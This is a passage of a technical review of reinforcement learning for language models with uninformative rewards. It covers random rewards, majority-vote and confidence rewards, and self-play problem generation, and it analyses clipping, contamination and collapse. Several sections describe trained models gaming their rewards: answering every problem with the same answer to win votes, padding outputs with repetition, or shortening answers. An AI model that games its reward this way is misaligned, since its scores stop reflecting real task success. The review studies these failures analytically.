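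If A happens to be correct, accuracy has risen from 50% to 93% by step 7, even though the reward carried no information. If B is correct, accuracy has fallen to 7%. Such gains and losses would roughly cancel over a large test if the model learned each problem separately, but it uses the same parameters for every problem. If A and B are two habits, such as working with or without Python code, a chance drift toward one of them can therefore raise or lower scores across the whole test.

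In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, training with a coin-toss checker left average accuracy almost unchanged, as this account predicts. The best-known experiment with random rewards had a very different result.

### The Qwen result

Shao and colleagues used GRPO, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. When a coin toss decided each reward, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Rewarding any output that put its answer in the required format raised accuracy by 13.8 points, and rewarding only particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Unlike the coin toss, these last two rewards depend on the output, because a model has to produce a readable answer to earn them. Shao and colleagues also suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right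 ones.

Changing the probability of a random reward from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 affected the speed of the improvement more than its final size. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain any reward, so nearly all groups produce no update.

Llama and OLMo models trained the same way mostly stayed flat or got worse. One difference is that, before the experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, which it could not run, and then made up the output. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

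Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, so the habit of using Python could account for much of the gain. The same sentence hurt other models, lowering the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points. Rewarding the word "python" also helped some models and hurt others. It improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Egashira and colleagues found that it destroyed the arithmetic of two other models.

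The starting score also makes the gain look larger than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% with its standard prompt, but Shao and colleagues found that it scored 68.8% when they put a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin before each question. This 19.4-point gain required no training and was only 2 points smaller than the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in an online critique of seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, that most of the papers understate how well the models performed before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model did when properly evaluated.

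A better prompt and a better habit show what training with random rewards could have improved, but they don't explain why rewards with no preferred direction moved the policy towards the better habit.

### Clipping as the cause

Shao and colleagues propose that the direction comes from GRPO's clipping step. They used each batch of rollouts for eight updates and set the clipping limit at 20%. Once a token's probability has moved that far from its value at sampling, clipping blocks updates that would move it further but not those that would bring it back, so the updates from random rewards no longer cancel on average.

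This limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops it from rising. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the limit is 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code.

If clipping causes the gain, removing it should remove the gain. Training without clipping, which was disabled in three different ways, produced no reliable improvement, although individual runs varied widely and some reached high scores. Two of the three ways also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which would reduce any effect of training.

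Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the same settings except for the prompt and got the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and calculated that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares sizes and ignores direction. The sum of $n$ random updates grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, but a bias in a constant direction grows as $n$, so a bias 17 times smaller than the random updates would match their sum after about 289 updates. The experiments don't settle the question either, because each side has only a few runs and the results vary widely. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* still gives clipping as the explanation, but now adds that gains from random rewards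 may not reflect real improvements in capability.

### Contamination of the benchmark

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Wu and colleagues that asked models to complete MATH-500 questions given only the beginning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.60% of the time, compared with 3.80% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards makes Qwen2.5 models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

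Questions written after a model's release can test whether contamination explains these gains. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 edition, which the model could not have seen, Shao and colleagues report that the gains from their uninformative and weak rewards largely disappeared, while true rewards kept a clear advantage. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the newer questions may also have been less like the model's training data in other ways, and each edition has only 30 questions. The model also stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar questions were changed, which pure recall cannot explain.

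Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that contamination is not the cause. Their result does not settle the question, because they list Llama among the model families without reported contamination but write elsewhere that this model's base and teacher models both show contamination.

Mao and colleagues provide better evidence. They generated new arithmetic word problems and used them to train successive saved versions of OLMo-2, a model with a well-documented training history. For the version saved at the end of general pretraining, true rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. The next version had also trained on 5 billion tokens of more selective, task-focused text. Its accuracy started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points,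 with four of eight runs ending between 59.0% and 77.5%.

Memorized answers cannot explain these gains because the problems were new, and the gains occurred in a model family where Shao and colleagues had found none. But the effect varied widely across twelve versions from this later stage of training, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and only three exceeding 10 points.

### The strength of the starting model

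Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the share of outputs that are already correct. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a perfect checker would give the correct ones a total advantage of 8 × (1 − 0.5) = 4. Random rewards lose some of this total. With 14 correct rollouts, the total is only 1.75, so less can be lost. Stronger models should therefore suffer less from random rewards and be more likely to improve.

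By the same formulas, however, random rewards lose the whole signal in both cases, an average of 4 in the first and 1.75 in the second. Correct outputs therefore have no average advantage, however strong the model is. The random variation around zero also shrinks, from a standard deviation of 1.0 to 0.66, which explains why strong models train more steadily but not why accuracy should rise.

Some of the experiments fit the prediction anyway. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement, while two stronger models made steady gains early on. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that may also be contaminated, did not make similar gains on the ordinary training problems.

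Mao and colleagues separated the effect of rollout quality from the effect of the model that learns from the rollouts. They took the last OLMo-2 version from general pretraining and the first from the later stage, and trained both on the same outputs and random rewards, 16 times for each combination.

| Source of the outputs | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
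|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of outputs. Both learners had the same number of correct outputs that happened to earn a reward, so that number cannot explain the difference between them. The later version also improved when its starting accuracy was only 13.5%.

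In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither setup gave the model a problem to solve, so the successful runs must have strengthened a general way of responding to mathematical prompts.

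The highest scores in these experiments come from picking the best of 32 runs, which requires an answer key and so reintroduces an external signal. The average gain is the fairer measure of what random rewards can do.

Even an average gain can arise by chance, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. If a model starts at 13.5%, moving its log-odds up by 3 gives an accuracy of about 76%, and moving them down by 3 gives about 0.8%. These average 38%, a gain of roughly 25 points from changes that favour neither direction. This may have contributed to the OLMo-2 results. It's a poor explanation for the Qwen2.5-Math-7B results, because that model started at 49.4%, where equal moves up and down nearly cancel out.

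### What remains disputed

None of these explanations passes every test, and Gupta and Joshi also treat the question as open. The best-supported claim is that the starting model must already have a useful way of answering that it doesn't use consistently. It is unclear why training with random rewards strengthens it. The two main experiments on clipping contradict each other, and contamination may have inflated the MATH-500 results without causing the effect. According to Chen and colleagues, another group found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm, but that group used a learning rate five times smaller and different training problems.

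It is also unclear how much the models gain beyond better use of what they already know. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that training may only teach a model to produce correct answers more reliably, and propose measuring pass@k to test this.

### Which settings lead to random text

Random rewards do not usually turn a policy's text into gibberish. In the two-answer example, they lower average entropy when the more likely answer has a probability below about 82%. Above that, they raise it, because a nearly certain policy has little entropy left to lose. Chen and colleagues derive the same threshold for a slightly different update rule. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was concentrated enough for entropy to rise on 358 of 500 training questions. In training, entropy rose without clipping, often while accuracy improved, and fell with clipping.

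A run can still break down for other reasons. In one run without clipping, the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150 its gradients became extremely large, and accuracy dropped sharply.

The table gives the expected result of each setting under GRPO. The entries for random rewards with an added term follow from the average update if clipping is ignored.

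| Reward | Added term | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | No change |
| Constant | KL penalty | Return to the reference policy |
| Constant | Entropy bonus | Uniformly random text |
| Constant | Both | A flattened reference policy, close to random text if the bonus is large |
| Random | None | Wandering, usually in readable text |
| Random | KL penalty | Wandering around the reference policy |
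| Random | Entropy bonus | Wandering towards random text |

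## Rewards taken from the model's own agreement and confidence

Rewards based on agreement or confidence need no answer key, but unlike a coin toss, they depend on what the policy wrote, so their updates push in a consistent direction. They help if the policy tends to agree with itself, or to be confident, when it is right.

### Three ways to compute the reward

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025), takes a majority vote. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, a script extracts their final answers, and each solution gets the reward

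$$r(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ gives the most common answer in its group}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The name comes from training on the test questions without their answers. The same reward works on any problems whose answers a script can compare, and some self-play systems use it on problems a model has invented.

Intuitor, a method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), does not compare answers. It rewards "self-certainty", which measures how far the policy's choices are from uniformly random ones. Write $\pi_t$ for the policy's distribution over the vocabulary at token $t$, $U$ for the uniform distribution and $T$ for the number of tokens in the output. The reward is

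$$r(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}(U\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

An entropy reward also favours confident outputs, but it measures confidence by the entropy at each token:

$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(\pi_t)$$

This is the reverse of an entropy bonus.

The two measures of confidence can disagree. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, and the policy gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each. The entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. If the policy instead splits its probability almost evenly between two tokens and gives the other two 0.01% each, the entropy rises to 0.70 and the self-certainty to 3.57. The entropy reward therefore favours the first policy, even though the second has higher self-certainty. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so a policy can increase it by making bad tokens less likely, even if it still gives two good tokens almost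 equal probability.

### Early gains

He and colleagues describe the early results of these methods as encouraging. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared the gains from a majority vote with those from true answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 solutions per problem on three collections: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and the 17,398 problems in DAPO, mostly from a competition-training website. They then tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the AMC, an easier American competition.

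The model's average accuracy peaked at about twice its starting level, whichever collection it trained on. On MATH and the older AIME problems, training on the majority vote essentially matched the best results from training on true answers. On DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance from true answers.

Some of this improvement may not come from information in the votes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, so both kinds of training may have strengthened the same useful behavior.

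### How agreement sharpens the policy

He and colleagues explain what a majority reward does to a single problem. As with any pass/fail reward, the KL optimum multiplies the odds of a rewarded output by $e^{1/b}$, and here the rewarded outputs are those with the majority answer. If $p$ is the policy's probability of giving the majority answer, one full step to the optimum therefore changes its odds to

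$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{1/b}\;\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right answer does not appear in this equation. Take a factor $e^{1/b}$ of 2, which corresponds to $b \approx 1.44$, and a problem on which a wrong answer is the most common:

| Full steps | Most common answer (wrong) | Right answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
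| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| 4 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

Agreement rises from 40% to 91% while accuracy falls from 35% to 5%. If the most common answer had been right, the same four steps would have raised accuracy from 40% to 91%.

The odds keep doubling because He and colleagues measure each step from the current policy. If the penalty were always tied to the starting model, the odds would double only once and the wrong answer would stay at 57%. But this protects the model only if the penalty is large. When He and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005, collapse came only about 40 steps later. They attribute this to oscillation between the two pressures, but the formula suggests a simpler reason. At $b = 0.005$, the optimum multiplies the odds by $e^{200}$, so even the best policy under the penalty is almost certain of the majority answer.

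Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum. He and colleagues' theorem covers this case under two assumptions:

1. The most common answer in the group is the same in every round as it was at the start.
2. Every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the optimum.

The majority answer's share then approaches 100%, and the combined share of the other answers shrinks roughly geometrically. With a factor of 2, each full step eventually halves that combined share, and each step that goes half the distance reduces it by a quarter. In the limit, the policy is the starting policy with all answers except the majority answer removed. It can still write varied solutions, but they all reach that answer.

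To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per update. In every run, the majority answer stayed the same over 50 updates, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5%.

With the usual eight rollouts, a close vote is much less stable. At the start of the example above, the right answer outvotes the leading wrong one in about 36% of groups of eight, if the remaining 25% is scattered over many answers. Luck in the first few rounds could therefore decide which answer takes over.

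### What the theorem leaves out

If every problem kept its initial majority answer, training could not lower average accuracy much. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 70%, 60% and 30% of its attempts on three problems, and gives the same wrong answer in 50% of its attempts on the third. Its average accuracy is 53%. Full sharpening takes accuracy on the three problems to 100%, 100% and 0%, which raises the average to 67%. A majority vote over many attempts would have had the same accuracy before training.

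On this account, training should raise single-attempt accuracy to about the level of the original majority vote and leave it there. In experiments, accuracy has risen well above that level and has also fallen far below its starting point.

The higher result comes from TTRL, which He and colleagues used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 100 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without the answers. The model's average accuracy reached 68.1%, compared with 50.8% for a majority vote over 1,024 attempts by the untrained model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%. Gains this large suggest that the most common answer changed from wrong to right on some problems, which the theorem assumes cannot happen. The researchers conclude that TTRL improves the model's ability and not just its consistency. However, the model's earlier training data may have included these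 problems, and TTRL could have helped it retrieve stored answers.

The majority answer to a problem can change because all problems share the same parameters, so training on one affects the answers to others. He et al. removed this influence by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems in separate runs, one problem per run. Each run lasted 100 passes with eight rollouts, and the reward was the average log-probability of the output's tokens, a confidence measure closely related to the entropy reward. On 22 of the 25 problems, training only sharpened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome mostly depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward tended to be correct.

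The same researchers then trained the model on each of six problems where the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and tested it on two other problems. Both answers changed from wrong to right, although training had reinforced errors. The evidence is thin because the test problems were the two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were probably easy to correct. But it shows that sharpening on one problem can change the answer to another.

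### The rise and fall of accuracy

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the full DAPO dataset. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty or entropy bonus, and measured accuracy on two editions of AIME and one of the AMC, with 32 attempts per problem. At first, training on majority-vote answers matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on true answers. Later, accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

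He and colleagues compared five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, entropy, average log-probability, and the probability of the whole output. For each, they varied the sampling temperature, the KL penalty, the number of rollouts and the number of updates per batch of outputs. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. With majority vote, runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 collapsed within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted through one pass over the data. When they combined the most stable settings and continued training, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

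They conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit, not an engineering problem. The experiments support this for the rewards that produced large gains, but self-certainty is a partial exception. It remained stable at every number of rollouts they tried, and a KL penalty kept it from collapsing. But it improved the model very little in those runs, so its stability may not be very useful.

The starting model made a large difference. With majority-vote rewards, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. For a Qwen model of similar size that had already been fine-tuned on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, the rewards matched the true ones more than 80% of the time throughout training. He et al. propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on true answers. The larger Qwen3-4B became unstable much sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

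### Short answers, repetition and random text

The form of the reward affects how the model fails. Accuracy declined gradually when the reward was a majority vote or self-certainty. The other three rewards led to strange outputs that follow from their formulas.

When the reward is the probability of the whole output, the model learns to write very short answers. The output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so if every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token output scores about 0.35 and a hundred-token output scores about 0.00003. A long, careful solution gets a lower reward than a brief guess even if the policy is equally confident at every step.

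He and colleagues suggest that averaging over the length of the output would reduce this bias. But averaging creates the opposite problem. In their own results, both averaged rewards, the entropy reward and the average log-probability, led the models to fill their outputs with repetition. Suppose a solution has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, so its average log-probability is −0.51. If the policy adds 200 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability of 0.99, the reward rises to −0.11, although the policy is no surer of its solution.

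Shafayat and colleagues found a more abrupt failure when the reward came from a majority vote. During training on DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps. Then the reward and the distance from the starting model jumped, and accuracy collapsed. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

After the collapse, the outputs were essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer for almost every problem. The majority reward depends only on the final answer, so once that answer wins every vote, nothing constrains the text before it. Entropy can also mislead as a warning sign here, because the text before the answers had very high entropy even though the answers themselves hardly varied.

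### Why every problem can end with the same answer

A policy gets the highest possible majority reward if it always gives the same answer to the same problem. A policy that solves every problem correctly does this, but so does one that answers 7 to everything. Both get the same reward, so the outcome depends on which is easier for training to reach.

Learning a separate answer for each problem takes many different changes to the parameters, but a single change can make the policy more likely to answer 7 on every problem. Once 7 is slightly more common, it wins a few close votes. The policy then receives a reward for writing 7, which makes 7 even more common.

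This process can stall because a problem produces no further updates once all eight of its rollouts agree. A model trained repeatedly on a few problems soon reaches this point on all of them. With a large collection, it keeps encountering problems on which its answers still differ.

He et al. tested the effect by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority vote as the reward on random subsets of DAPO, from 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 updates with 32 problems each, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training was stable on 32 or 128 problems and collapsed on 512 or more. When they repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

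They suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only on those problems. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that after training on 512. A factor of two is small for such different outcomes, and the KL divergence measures only how far the model moved, not why the larger set moves it towards a single answer.

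### Ding's race between two processes

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, October 2026), a single-author preprint, offers a mathematical explanation of the dataset-size effect. Its tests use simulations and a very small neural network, not a pretrained language model.

In the model's simplest form, each problem has two possible answers, A and B. Let $p$ be the probability of A and $z$ its log-odds. With a majority vote over three attempts, the average update to $z$ is proportional to

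$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is zero at $p = 0.5$, where neither answer has an advantage, positive above that, and negative below. It is largest at $p \approx 0.79$ and falls towards zero as the policy becomes certain.

Ding then links the problems through a shared parameter $v$, which represents anything that moves all the answers in the same direction, such as a preference for a particular number. The log-odds for problem $i$ are $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ affects only that problem and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect. With $N$ problems and learning rate $\eta$, the average change is

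$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}\,F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

where $\overline{F}$ is the average of $F$ over all the problems. The term with $F(z_i)$ is separate sharpening. It contains $1/N$ because each problem receives only that fraction of the training. The term with $\overline{F}$ is a common shift. It has no $1/N$ because every problem contributes to the updates of $v$.

If half the problems lean towards A and the other half lean towards B by the same amount, their effects on $v$ cancel. But sampling always creates a small imbalance, and Ding shows that it grows while most problems are undecided.

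Suppose the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 60% on every problem, and chance then shifts all the probabilities slightly towards A. Where the model prefers A, the probability of A rises to 62.4%, and where it prefers B, the probability of B falls to 57.6%. By the formula for $F$, each problem where the model prefers A now pushes $v$ towards A with a strength of 0.058, while each of the others pushes it towards B with a strength of only 0.037, so the shift towards A grows.

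If the problems start at 90%, the same shift in log-odds moves them to 90.9% and 89.1%. The strengths are now 0.068 towards A and 0.076 towards B, so the shift shrinks. The boundary between the two cases is at 79%, where $F$ is largest.

The outcome is a race. Separate sharpening carries each problem towards 79%, beyond which it is safe, while the common shift grows and may change some answers before they get there. Adding problems slows the separate sharpening but not the common shift. Collapse therefore becomes likely above a critical number of problems:

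$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, and $G$ is the logarithm of the ratio of $F$'s largest value to its starting value. $G$ is large for undecided problems and falls to zero at 79%.

In Ding's simulations, the numerator came to about 2.6. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and problems starting at 62%, $G$ is 0.514, so the formula predicts a critical number of about 510. The simulations put it at 536. In runs above this number, the majority reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is what a single answer would score. The starting confidence had a large effect:

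| Starting share of the preferred answer | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|
| 54% | 189 |
| 62% | 536 |
| 75% | 8,740 |
| Above 79% | No collapse at any size tested |

It is a coincidence that 536 is close to the threshold He and colleagues found, which is somewhere between 128 and 512 problems. Ding chose $\lambda = 0.1$ for the simulation, and nobody has measured the corresponding quantity in a language model.

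Ding also considers an effect that protects the policy. Becoming more confident about one problem may make the policy more confident in its existing answers to others, so that its answers to all the problems sharpen together and leave the danger zone sooner. When this effect is strong enough, Ding's model predicts no collapse at any number of problems.

### A test in a small Transformer

To see whether real networks behave this way, Ding trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. Ding first trained each network briefly on true answers, to an accuracy between 82% and 92%, and then replaced those answers with a majority vote over three of the network's own attempts.

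One version of the network cannot have a general preference for either answer. It processes each input twice, once with the two halves exchanged, and subtracts one result from the other, so any constant preference cancels. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared preference back through an adjustable bias, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

The experiment shows that a shared preference is enough to cause the collapse, but the zero in the other condition is partly a result of the network's design. That network must give opposite answers to an input and its mirror image, so no training could make it answer "greater" to everything. The design also encodes the fact that swapping the halves of the input reverses the correct answer.

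The ordinary network provides better evidence on the effect of dataset size. For one starting model, none of the six runs trained on 16 problems collapsed, while every run trained on 512 or more did. Making the starting model less confident also led to more collapses, as the theory predicts.

The theory was less successful at predicting individual cases. Ding measured the shared effects in each network before training and used them in a simulation, without fitting it to the outcomes. For each network configuration and dataset size, the simulation predicted whether most runs would collapse. It was right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The simulation ranked the runs well by risk, but it missed many collapses, including those in 17 of 42 runs with a network for which the theory predicted almost no growth in the common shift. One reason is that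 the shared effects changed during training. In one network, the protective effect fell to about a sixth of its initial strength in the first pass over the data.

Ding also tried a direct remedy, a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across each batch. With a large enough bonus, the network no longer gave a single answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It had learned a balanced rule unrelated to the sums. A developer who only checks that a model's answers remain varied would miss this failure.

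In Ding's simulations with GRPO, larger groups raise the critical number of problems, from 548 with three attempts per group to 1,557 with sixteen. In language model experiments, however, He et al. found that larger groups made Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapse sooner. Both findings can be true. Training on all of DAPO probably involves more problems than the critical number for any group size, and larger groups may then only speed up the collapse. No one has yet tested this explanation or measured Ding's quantities in a pretrained model.

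### When training on agreement can be safe

The dataset-size effect is also the best argument for agreement rewards. Users often have a small set of questions without answers, and training on only those questions appears to be fairly safe. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Accuracy rose on those problems and on AIME 2024, then levelled off without collapsing. When they used the same method on all of DAPO, accuracy rose and then fell, as usual.

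Training on a small set of problems can improve accuracy even when the majority votes are wrong. He et al. chose 32 DAPO problems on which the model's most common answer across 64 attempts was incorrect and had more than 40% of the votes. During training, the majority vote among eight attempts matched the true answer on one or two problems at a few early steps, and on none after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

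The votes on those 32 problems contained almost no correct answers, so the gain must have come from something more general. Training may, for example, have strengthened the model's habit of finishing solutions and stating a clear final answer. He and colleagues cite work that attributes early gains from such rewards to learning the correct output format. Earlier experiments with Qwen models also support a general cause, since rewarding particular wrong answers improved their scores too.

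The training only did harm on the 32 problems themselves, because the model became more certain of its wrong answers. This matters for test-time training, which aims to answer the questions in the training set. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several test sets in this way and compared votes over 32 attempts before and after. The improvement was noticeable but limited, and greater on the larger sets. By the end, the model's attempts at nearly every question all gave the same answer. A user who can run 32 attempts per question may therefore get most of the benefit by voting without training, although He and colleagues' larger gains on AIME 2024 suggest that this depends on the setup.

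For larger collections, Shafayat and colleagues tried training on fixed labels, computed once by majority vote from the starting model. A policy that answers 7 to every problem is then rewarded only where the fixed label is 7, because its answers no longer change the labels. Training was much more stable, and the model performed about as well as it did with continually updated votes.

Fixed labels do not protect fully. He et al. also fixed the votes in one run, with 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates without sampling new outputs. Agreement with the stored votes reached 100%, and accuracy on all three tests fell to zero. The outputs were far out of date by then, so this run is weak evidence about fixed labels with fresh samples. But it shows that a policy can fit stored votes perfectly and lose its ability to solve other problems.

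Choosing easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the starting model's answers agreed most often, which they could select without true answers. The model did not collapse in three passes over this subset, and it performed comparably to a model trained on the whole collection with true answers. In Ding's model, problems with strong initial agreement start closer to the safe region or already inside it, which may explain the result.

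The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse, but that takes some outside information, because the reward keeps rising throughout the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with true answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small sample was enough to keep most of the gain. Developers can also use some true answers in the training itself.

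## Models that invent their own problems

Agreement rewards replace the answer key, but someone still has to supply the problems. In self-play, the model does this too, acting both as a proposer that invents problems and as a solver that attempts them. If the two roles improve together, the model need never run out of problems at the right level. The hard part is deciding which invented problems are worth training on.

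### Why the proposer aims for the middle

A typical round of self-play has four steps.

1. The proposer writes a problem, often after seeing a few earlier ones.
2. A program checks that the problem is usable, for example that a formal statement is well-formed.
3. The solver makes several attempts, and a checker scores them.
4. The solver trains on those scores, and the proposer trains on a reward computed from the solver's success rate.

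A single model can play both roles with different prompts.

A proposer that earned a reward whenever the solver succeeded would write trivial problems, and one that earned a reward whenever the solver failed would write impossible ones. Neither kind gives the solver a signal under GRPO, because all its attempts get the same score. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, therefore use this reward, where $s$ is the share of successful attempts:

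$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They describe it as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula gives most to a problem that the solver gets right only once. The preference for the middle comes from sampling. A very hard problem usually produces no success at all, and then the proposer gets nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$ and it makes $n$ attempts, the proposer's expected reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^n$. With eight attempts, this gives:

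| Solver's true success rate | Proposer's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The peak is at 26%. With 64 attempts it would move to about 6%, so a larger sampling budget pushes the proposer towards harder problems.

### From axioms, from Lean and from Python

The purest version of this idea uses no human text. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) gave a randomly initialized network only the axioms of a field, such as arithmetic or group theory, and a program that enforces the rules of proof. An untrained network would otherwise write gibberish, so at each step their system, Minimo, allows only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. A tree search guided by the same network then searches for proofs of those statements.

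Minimo measures a statement's difficulty by how unlikely its proof was under the current policy. It labels the least likely tenth of proofs "hard", trains the network to write statements with a given label, and then prompts it for hard ones. At first the search proves only 10–20% of these statements. To learn from the failures, Minimo also collects whatever else the search proved along the way. For example, a search that fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may prove 2 + 1 = 3, which then becomes a training example. Without this step, the network went back to writing easy statements.

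After five rounds of 200 statements each, the network had also improved on human-written theorems it had never seen, including 35 from a logic textbook. But its harder problems were mostly longer ones. In group theory, early statements included e = e, where multiplying by e changes nothing. By the last round, the statement with the longest proof was that if $e = (g^{-1})^2$, then $e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$. Poesia and colleagues explain that Minimo cannot store a theorem and use it as a lemma. Every proof has to start from the axioms, so the easiest way to make a problem harder is to make it longer.

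*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) applied self-play to pretrained language models and Lean to get past the point where training stalls because the prover finds too few new proofs. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026), STP's proposer is given a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related theorem that the current prover can barely prove. STP needs hand-made "elegancy" filters to discard artificially complicated statements. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's problems still tend to cluster on a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied.

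*Absolute Zero* applies the loop to programming. The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For example, a program might reverse a word and append the original, so that "ab" gives "baab". The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python supplies the right answer and checks the solver's, so the proposer can pose a problem without knowing its solution.

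The training problems were all about code, but the average mathematics score rose by 10.9 points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 for its coding variant. The system's average score across mathematics and code was 1.8 points higher than that of earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. The "zero" in the name means that this training used no human-selected problems, but the Qwen models had already learned from human text and code. Another Qwen model gained more than 20 points in mathematics from random rewards, so part of the improvement here may also come from better use of existing skills.

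### A third role to judge the problems

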